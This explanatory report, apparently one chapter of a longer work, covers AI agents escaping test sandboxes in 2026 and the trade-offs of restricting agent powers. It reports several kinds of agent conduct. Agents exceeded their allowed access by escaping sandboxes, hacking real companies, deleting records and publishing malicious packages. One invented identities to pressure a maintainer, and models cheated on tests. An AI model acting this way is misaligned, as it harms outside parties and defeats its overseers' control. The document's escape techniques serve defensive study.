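In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford and the UK's AISI tested whether AI agents can use these kinds of weaknesses. Their benchmark is called SandboxEscapeBench.

Each of its 18 tasks gives an agent a shell in a container with one known weakness planted in it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which holds a file of secret text outside the container. An agent that returns the text has escaped from the container but is still inside the virtual machine. The prompt tells the agent to get out but doesn't identify the weakness.

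Eight tasks involve the container runtime and its settings, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, software that manages large numbers of containers. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a security professional familiar with container escapes. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take less than half an hour.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) per attempt. The larger models did well at levels 1 and 2, which include most of the common misconfigurations. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved any task at levels 4 or 5. Across all tasks, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped about half the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped 18% of the time. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

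These results were soon out of date. In April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts.

Mythos Preview had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier models. This probably helped, because success rates had risen with the budget in the first round of tests. But it can't be the whole explanation, since three other new models with the same budget, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, each failed in 30 to 32 attempts, while Mythos Preview failed in 14. In all 14, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it while trying to break out. A crash doesn't mean that the sandbox held, but Marchand and colleagues count it as a failed attempt because it would attract attention in a real deployment and leave the agent unable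 to act.

The benchmark measures whether a model can exploit a weakness that is already in a sandbox. It can't measure how often deployed sandboxes have weaknesses, because the researchers put one in every task. All the weaknesses were also public, with known methods of attack, so the models' training data may have described them. The benchmark doesn't require agents to find new weaknesses or to escape from virtual machines.

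Models found four ways out that the researchers had not planned, including two that used default login details the researchers had left in the virtual machine. If specialists testing for escapes can overlook a default password, other operators probably do too. The comparison of five sandbox products also found unfixed serious flaws in two and a privileged container in a third.

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to assume that an ordinary Docker container is not enough. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program doesn't need.

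### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox during a test. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them, but nobody had deliberately weakened the sandbox.

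The sandbox was meant to keep the agents off the public internet. OpenAI (2026) explained when it first disclosed the incident that the agents could only install software packages, through a service that OpenAI hosted itself. This service was a copy of JFrog's Artifactory. The agents could contact the service, and the service could contact the internet, so the agents had some authority over the internet without permission to use it, much as Bob could read Alice's file.

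The agents found previously unknown software flaws in Artifactory and used them to get online. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also gained administrator access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On other services, they used accounts whose login details had already been exposed online. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

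Parts of the enclosure other than Artifactory also failed. Two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that their sandbox ran in. On 19 July, other agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over the machine underneath it. The agents therefore exploited previously unknown flaws as well as this one, which OpenAI could have read about.

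Agents had already taken control of Artifactory in late June through a different flaw. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July and blocked the functions with that flaw. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

The test itself may have encouraged the agents to look for a way out, because an agent that can't solve its task has a reason to try everything it can reach, including the sandbox's defenses. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The agents used Artifactory to leave each other notes, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

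### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and then searched about 481 million records without finding others as serious.

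Claude was not supposed to have internet access in any of the four, and its prompts told it so. But the tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a company that makes cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left those environments connected to the internet, so the agents could get out without exploiting a flaw. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

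| Model | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties' systems. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took login details and user data, and deleted records. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, and got into a security company's database. |
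| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. |

Irregular's tests caused problems for two other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. The cause was again a misconfigured test environment, and Irregular found no effects beyond the site's data.

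During cybersecurity testing, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a security flaw in the systems of another company, which Meta hasn't named. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access. According to an unnamed source quoted by Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model changed some of the hacked company's internal systems.

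Irregular says the Meta incident had the same cause as Anthropic's and did not involve a "sandbox escape", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Irregular seems to use that term only when an agent breaks through a barrier. This report uses it whenever an agent reaches anything the sandbox was meant to keep out of reach, so these incidents count. By Irregular's account, one supplier's error exposed outsiders to models from three developers.

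A milder incident involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese AI company Moonshot. It was disclosed by Frontier Security, an American company that was testing the model on a defensive task, rather than by Moonshot. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the sandbox's outgoing connection open. Kimi K3 downloaded the answers to the test from GitHub but didn't attack anyone. Insurance Journal (2026) explains that Frontier ran the test independently, using software that AISI gives away, although some headlines said the model had broken out of AISI's sandbox.

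Misconfiguration thus caused far more of the summer's incidents than software flaws did. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went looking, and the two organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks. Other developers may have had similar incidents without knowing it, so the number of disclosures is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen.

All the incidents also occurred in cybersecurity tests. Most of the agents had been told to attack something, and most ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible for an agent editing a spreadsheet but less reassuring for one that reads a stranger's instruction to attack something.

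### Harm through permitted connections

In AISI's July incident, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project without escaping its sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the testers had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and that no agent tried to break out. Agents still took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

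Allowlists are meant to restrict a sandbox to approved servers, but the filters that enforce them can have flaws. In October 2026 the security start-up AIR announced a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could get an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server directly, so its filter did not detect a violation.

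AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, though it couldn't rule this out. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it didn't yet know how to fix the problem. The flaw is harder to fix than an ordinary programming error because the filter depends on how approved servers behave, and Vercel doesn't control them.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had begun strengthening its research systems two months earlier. After the incident, it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

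Data can also leave a sandbox as a file that another program trusts. In July, Pillar Security found flaws of this kind in four coding products, including Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, explains that the agents stayed inside their sandboxes but wrote files that trusted software outside later ran. OpenAI's documentation already warns Codex users about build scripts, but in Cursor the editor itself ran the agent's command without any action by the user. Cursor has fixed its flaw.

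Researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux kernel flaw to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of its virtual machine and into the host Mac, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. The kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, but users who still run it on their own computers could remain exposed.

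### Ability and inclination

An agent escapes only if it is able to and it tries. SandboxEscapeBench is meant to measure ability, but a model's willingness to try also affects its score. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran out, which Claude Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2's score may therefore be low partly because it gave up or declined to continue, and someone who persuaded it to keep going might get a higher score.

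Testers can measure a model's inclination to escape by using a sandbox that is easy to get out of, so that the result depends less on skill. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with a sandbox it had weakened on purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model is better at finding flaws, so the drop probably reflects a change in inclination rather than a loss of skill.

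A 3.1% rate adds up over many tasks. If every job offered the same temptation and the jobs were independent, the chance of at least one such act would reach about 50% after 22 jobs. Most ordinary work is probably less tempting than these scenarios, which would make the real rate lower. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

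The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, twice its rate in the weakened sandbox. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

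In July, Anthropic thought the original incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because Claude had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. After further study, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

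Other developers' models also go beyond their instructions. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on the cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as doing something prohibited or outside the task's scope to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions from its public products. This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests exaggerate the danger from those products, but an attacker may still be able to override the instructions.

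A model's low inclination to break rules therefore helps most when the risk is that it would break them to complete its own task. It helps less against prompt injection or a malicious user, because the attacker supplies the motive. In those cases, safety depends on whether the sandbox has a weakness and whether the model can exploit it. Mythos Preview's results suggest that operators should assume a leading model can exploit any publicly known weakness in a container.

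### Whether leaving a power out would have helped

For each incident we can ask which power the operator could have left out, and what the task would have lost.

| Incident | Power to leave out | Likely effect | Loss to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Fetching packages during the test | Closes the route the agents used | Agents have only the software installed beforehand |
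| Irregular's and Frontier's tests | Any route to the internet | Prevents the incident | None, since the tests were meant to run without one |
| AISI's test | Sending anything to outside sites except requests for approved downloads | Prevents the malicious code submission | The test is less like a real attack |
| OpenAI's training sandbox | Any outside connection | Prevents the incident | None, unless the training task needs a connection |
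| Vercel's filter | Secrets stored in the sandbox | Protects the secrets but not other data | Small, if a proxy can add passwords to requests |
| Cursor and similar products | Writing files that trusted programs run | Prevents this kind of escape, if the list of files is complete | The user has to do some of the project's setup |
| Claude Cowork | Access to folders that the job doesn't need | Reduces what is at risk but may not stop the escape | None, if the user chooses the folders correctly |

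OpenAI afterwards removed the capability by taking Artifactory out of the research environment and, at first, blocking all outgoing connections. It also began requiring every job to run in a microVM. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that its stricter controls slowed research.

A less disruptive arrangement would be to install packages and then disconnect the network before the agent starts, as the cloud version of Codex does. An agent that later needed another package would have to do without it. Even this might not have stopped the agents in July, because they had also taken over the virtual machine around their sandbox and might have found another service to attack from there. Removing Artifactory would have closed the route they used, but we can't tell whether it was the only one.

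In Irregular's tests, the developers believed they had left out internet access and told the models so, but nobody had cut it off. Programmers make a similar mistake when they believe a function can't reach the command line but it can. Anthropic says that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests began could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Such a check takes little effort, and cutting off the internet would not have weakened the tests, because an agent needs a network connection to the practice target but not to anything else.

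AISI faced a harder choice because its testers wanted the agents to have what a human attacker would have. A list of approved sites might not have helped much, since GitHub is an obvious place to get tools and was also where the agent submitted its malicious code. To allow downloading but block posting, the testers would have needed a proxy that inspects requests, and that proxy could have had flaws, as Artifactory did. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding finer controls to its simulated networks.

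An operator could also have left out the shell. An agent whose only tool was a function for submitting answers could not have scanned a network or run an attack, even with the internet connection open. But it couldn't have done the tests either, because they measured how well a model can break into computers. Leaving out the shell would also limit coding agents, though less severely, since much of their value comes from running programs that nobody chose in advance.

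## What leaving powers out costs in usefulness

A coding agent without a shell can't run a program that nobody chose in advance. This is one of four ways that leaving powers out makes an agent less useful, and people often confuse them when arguing about usefulness.

Leaving powers out may prevent an agent from finishing some tasks, as when the invoice agent receives a file it can't read. Existing software may not run, because its developers assumed a program can open any file its user can. Someone has to decide which powers each agent gets, and revise the decision as the work changes. Building agents this way takes skills that few programmers have.

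Time and money can reduce the last three drawbacks. But leaving out a power always means the agent can't do some tasks its user might ask for.

### Lost tasks

Researchers have measured how many tasks agents complete under TACIT, the seL4 kernel and CaMeL:

| System | Change in tasks completed | What the test compared |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | 5 fewer software repairs out of 300; gains of 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points in customer service | Writing checked Scala programs against calling tools |
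| seL4 | 10 points lower, on 37 tasks | Having only the task's functions against having all of them |
| CaMeL | 21.6 points lower on average; 13.4 for the two strongest models | Planning before reading any data against choosing each step in turn |

The tasks differ too much to rank the three designs by these figures. A customer-service agent needs the same few functions, so it loses little when the others are missing. CaMeL does worst on work where each result determines the next step, and industrial maintenance probably involves a lot of such work.

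The seL4 test used a small model from 2024, while the CaMeL test included some of the strongest models of 2026, which lost less usefulness than the others. If strong models are generally better at completing tasks under a restriction, the seL4 figure may overstate what a current model would lose.

It may also understate the loss, because the functions in that test came from the benchmark's solution to each task. TACIT's developers wrote functions for a whole field of work without knowing which task would come next, which is closer to what a company has to do. CaMeL's agents kept all their tools but had to commit to a plan early.

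All three tests probably miss some of the usefulness lost when powers are left out. People who build benchmarks for tool-using agents usually write the tasks and tools together, so every task has a suitable tool. Such a test wouldn't include an invoice in a format nobody planned for.

### Lending a power for one step

A developer can grant an agent a power for only part of a job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and grants powers only for as long as a step needs them.

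Before the agent starts, someone writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent has at the beginning, what it may ask for, what ends each loan, and what is always forbidden. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a file called `src/api.py` and carry the change through to `src/serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to the API file, its tests and the command that runs them.
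2. It asks for the serialization file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates handles, which are references that work only for that file and that loan.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO ran them itself, so it trusts the result and ends the loan.
5. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

The agent can't extend a loan by writing that it needs more time, and it can never read the project's packaging notes because the contract forbids it. The mechanism resembles Redell's 1974 forwarder but adds a rule for when to turn the switch off.

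To test the expiry rule, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that lent the same powers at the same moments but never took them back. Both succeeded in all ten runs, which included repeats of the same tasks. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused every time and the copy always allowed it. In six further cases, the model received a planted instruction to use an old handle to change a file, alter version-control data or contact an outside address. The copy carried out all six actions and PORTICO none. These tests confirm that expiry blocks the reuse of old powers, but they don't show how often an agent would misuse a leftover power in ordinary work.

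The cost in completed tasks is clearest in a set of 37 coding tasks, which the model Qwen3-Coder 30B attempted five times each:

| Setup | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 97% | 92% |
| Sandbox with fixed rules | 97% | 91% |
| PORTICO with loans | 87% | 100% |
| PORTICO without loans | 21% | 100% |

In the last row, an agent limited to the capabilities it started with completed only 21% of tasks. Letting it ask for more recovered most of the failures. But many of these tasks were designed to need something outside the starting set, so the 21% doesn't predict how an agent would do on typical work. The perfect scores in the right-hand column are also less impressive than they look, because the same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what the scorer counted as a violation.

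Ending loans can also prevent agents from completing tasks. On 14 tasks in real Python projects such as Flask and Requests, PORTICO completed all 14, as did every other setup. In further runs with other models, it succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while the version whose loans never ended succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the failures to loans that ended too early, contracts that offered no trusted way to renew them, and models that didn't request them again.

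The argument for accepting this loss of usefulness is that users can see an unfinished task and fix the contract, whereas nobody notices an unneeded power until something uses it. This argument is good if people do fix the contracts. Java developers could also fix the permissions they gave code under the Security Manager, but many granted every permission instead.

In the seL4 test, the model could see functions it wasn't allowed to use, which may have wasted some of its effort. Santos-Grueiro tested whether hiding unavailable options helps. On four tasks, the agent succeeded in 5 of 20 runs whether or not the options were hidden. With them hidden, its forbidden attempts fell from 84 to 67 on those tasks but rose from 39 to 48 on another set. Hiding functions doesn't seem to recover much of the lost usefulness.

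### Writing the lists

Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write a contract. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) give some figures for a simpler kind of list. They studied Model Context Protocol tool servers, which often run with all of the user's permissions.

AgentBound gives each server a list of the kinds of power it needs, much like the permissions of an Android app. These include reading files, contacting other computers, running commands and using the camera. A container blocks any that aren't on the server's list. The server's code doesn't have to change, so AgentBound largely avoids the work of rewriting existing software.

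To write each list, GPT-5 mini reads a server's code and documentation five times and produces a draft each time. GPT-5 then combines the drafts, checking them against the code. Bühler and colleagues generated lists this way for 296 popular servers. Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 of those servers, and the generated lists were 96.4% accurate when compared with the handwritten ones.

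That figure counts yes-or-no answers, one for each of 17 kinds of power on each of 48 servers. The models agreed with the researchers on 787 of the 816 answers. Most were probably easy, since hardly any server uses a camera or Bluetooth. Someone who gave every server the same list (network access, reading files and reading environment variables) would get about nine answers in ten right, by a rough estimate based on how common each power is.

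The result is worse when whole lists are counted, since only 28 of the 48 matched exactly. Of the 29 wrong answers, 23 were omissions, which would stop a server from doing something it needs to do, and the other six granted too much. Bühler and colleagues also report that the generated lists included 96% of the powers on the handwritten ones. That is hard to reconcile with 23 omissions, because it would mean that the researchers had listed about 12 of the 17 powers for the average server, but only four kinds were needed by about half the servers or more.

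The researchers also sent lists to the developers of 96 servers. Seventy-one didn't reply, 17 accepted the list, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's 80.9% accuracy figure from this survey is 17 out of the 21 who accepted or rejected the list.

Even so, the models save a lot of labour. Each researcher spent eight hours on 24 servers, or 20 minutes per list. The models produced two versions of the list for each of the 296 servers for $99.25, or about 17 cents per list. Correcting a draft with one or two mistakes will usually take a developer less time than writing a list from scratch.

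But these lists leave out the hardest decisions. A list may show that a server needs the network but not which addresses, or that it reads files but not which folders. Someone has to supply those details when the server starts, and again whenever the folder changes. One of the developers objected that permission to read environment variables should specify which variables. AgentBound leaves that to the user, and the study of handwritten permission rules found that users tend to approve what they are asked to approve.

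The lists also cover everything a server might do, which can be far more than the current task requires. In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped attacks that tried to access files or addresses that weren't permitted. It couldn't stop one that instructed the agent to redirect a cryptocurrency payment, because payments were allowed.

### Why the shell is the hard case

Lists like these work only if someone can name each power separately. A shell makes that very difficult, because permission to run commands includes most of the other permissions. An agent with an unrestricted shell can read and change files, contact other computers, install packages and use any login the user has left on the machine.

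Some of the 296 servers in AgentBound control an Android phone connected to the computer. When the models had to describe these servers in Android's own terms, they listed specific permissions, such as reading text messages. Bühler and colleagues count those as mistakes because the servers reach the phone through a command-line tool and so need permission to run commands. Listing the command permission is technically correct, but it tells the user much less, since a server that makes phone calls and one that compiles code can have the same entry.

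PORTICO tries to recover the detail by reading each command, working out where it can which files, hosts and packages the command would affect, and checking them against the contract. If it can't classify a command, it refuses it or asks for approval. Santos-Grueiro audited this only on the commands that came up in the experiments, which are a small part of what a shell accepts. Earlier attempts to judge commands by their text give little reason for confidence, since most of the published lists of forbidden commands had gaps.

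Reading a command isn't enough to tell what it will do if it runs tests on code the agent has just changed. PORTICO can allow or block the tests, but what they can do once running depends on the sandbox, which PORTICO assumes is already in place.

A developer could instead remove the shell and write functions for building, testing and searching, but nobody can list in advance everything a repair will need. TACIT's small loss on software repairs doesn't show how an agent would do with no way to run commands at all, because TACIT's programs can still start other programs from a permitted list.

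A coding agent therefore loses much of its usefulness without the shell, but keeping the shell undoes much of the benefit of leaving other capabilities out. The developer can still limit what the sandbox around the shell contains and can reach. The choice is easier for an agent that only reads invoices or books meetings, because it rarely needs a program that doesn't already exist.

### Old code and new skills

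Some of the best evidence about existing software and programmers' skills comes from CHERI, a processor design with capabilities built in, rather than from AI agents.

In an ordinary C program, a pointer is a number that gives a location in memory, and a faulty program can use it to reach memory that it shouldn't. On a CHERI processor, a pointer is a capability, meaning that it also records the stretch of memory the program may reach through it and what the program may do there. The processor stops a program that goes outside those limits or uses a pointer that has lost this record.

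Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, gave nine people with C experience an hour each to make an 89-line program work on CHERI. All had read two introductory guides totalling 76 pages and could explain what a CHERI capability is. The task required changing the types of five variables.

The compiler gave two warnings. All nine participants dealt with the first, but only six dealt with the second, which was about a pointer that the program stored as an ordinary number and passed through several functions. Changing the type in just one function removed the warning, but the program still crashed. Five participants had been confident that the warnings wouldn't affect the running program.

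The participants mostly understood why the code broke CHERI's rules but couldn't work out how to fix it. Many began changing things at random, which Alhindi and Hallett call "floundering". One participant said, "I'm charging around just hoping to change things!"

The study tested nine newcomers in a two-hour session, so we can't infer from it how experienced CHERI programmers would do. Participants generally described capabilities in more detail after the session than before, so practice may help. Still, the study shows that someone can learn the theory of capabilities and struggle with a small program.

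*Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) followed 15 teams from companies and universities for up to a year as they moved defence-related software to an experimental CHERI computer made by Arm. The code often needed few changes. For one library of 216,650 lines, the team wrote ten new lines to set up the build and changed another 39. Teams sometimes spent much longer finding the lines to change than changing them.

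The teams had more trouble with libraries, tools and documentation than with the code itself. One team couldn't install a Python package because it depends on numpy and scipy, two widely used libraries that weren't available for the operating system. Others had to work without their usual editors and debuggers. Poor documentation slowed almost every team. Some of these problems arose because the computer was experimental, and they would ease if more people used CHERI.

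The encouragingly low number of changed lines applies mainly to memory protection, where the compiler works out each pointer's limits automatically. CHERI can also divide a program into compartments with separate powers, which is closer to what an agent designer has to do. A person must decide which powers each compartment may hold, and teams found the least guidance on this decision. At one meeting of CHERI developers, the teams felt that people didn't agree on what a compartment was.

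The difficulty can also weaken the protection. Faily found that some of the CHERI compiler's default settings offer less security to keep old code working, and recommended removing them even though this would make CHERI harder to adopt.

### Why capability languages stayed rare

Object-capability languages have been available for decades, but few programmers have used one. Mike Hearn's *Why not object capability languages?* (2025) started a discussion of why, and some respondents disputed that the idea is rare.

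One reader pointed out that the essay didn't cover Binder, the system that Android programs use to communicate. A program can use only the Binder references it has received, and can pass them on to other programs. Hearn agreed and added that Apple has a similar system, XPC. In *Capabilities in production systems* (2025), an online discussion among supporters of capabilities, one participant also counted the sharing links in Google Docs and Dropbox as an example, since they can give access to a document without a separate list of permitted readers.

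These examples are real, but they are weaker than E or Joe-E. A sharing link is text, so anyone who sees it can copy it, and the rules that control how references spread inside a program don't apply to it. Binder follows those rules, but Android puts its ordinary permission system on top, so many developers never deal with the references directly.

The examples suggest one reason the languages stayed rare. Binder, XPC and sharing links all work between programs, so a developer can adopt them without rewriting each program's internals. A language's guarantee depends on all of the code, because if one old library can still open any file, everything that can call the library may be able to do so too. *Gradual Compartmentalization via Object Capabilities Tracked in Types* (2024) says that programmers who wanted object capabilities have so far had to convert everything at once. The paper proposes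 a way to convert a program piece by piece, with the compiler tracking which capabilities each piece can use.

LavaMoat, which MetaMask uses, is based on Hardened JavaScript and offers another gradual route. It limits each outside package in an existing JavaScript program to the powers on a list. Developers don't have to rewrite the packages, but someone has to maintain a separate list of permissions, which object capabilities were supposed to make unnecessary.

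Early adopters also give up more than later ones. Faily describes a deadlock over CHERI in which chip makers want to see demand before they invest, while software companies want evidence that the chips are worth the trouble. Similarly, programmers avoid a new language that has few libraries, so few people write libraries for it.

This evidence suggests that the drawbacks of capability languages come early and fall on whoever adopts them first, and that for a long time most companies could manage without the protection. It doesn't show that these languages fail to protect the programs people write in them.

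### Whether models can do the extra work

Leaving powers out could now reduce usefulness much less, because AI models write a lot of code, and that code doesn't have to be convenient for a person to write. The least certain premise in the case for object capabilities was that programmers would keep passing exactly the right references despite the tedium, which shouldn't stop a model.

There is some evidence for this. Models had seen little Scala with capture checking, yet TACIT's compiler accepted at least 92% of their programs. With AgentBound, a first draft that had taken 20 minutes cost 17 cents. Neither CHERI study involved AI models, but a coding agent looks well suited to finding 39 lines among 216,650 when a compiler can check the result.

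Models aren't reliably good at this, however. In LACUNA, the compiler rejected most of the weaker model's code on one set of tasks. Stronger models will probably do better.

Deciding which powers an agent may have is harder to delegate, because an agent seeking a power can't safely write the rule that grants it. PORTICO lets the agent request only what the contract already mentions. AgentBound has models write the lists before any task begins, and the server's developer is supposed to review them. In both designs, someone other than the working agent makes the final decision, and that person's time doesn't get cheaper as models improve.

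Writing new functions faster also doesn't make the agent as general as one with a shell. Suppose the invoice agent receives a spreadsheet in a format it can't read. A developer might take a day to write a function that reads it, and a model might take a minute. If the agent can use the function without anyone checking it, the agent is running whatever code a model writes, which the design was meant to prevent. If someone checks the function first, the agent has to wait for that person, and again when the next unfamiliar format arrives.
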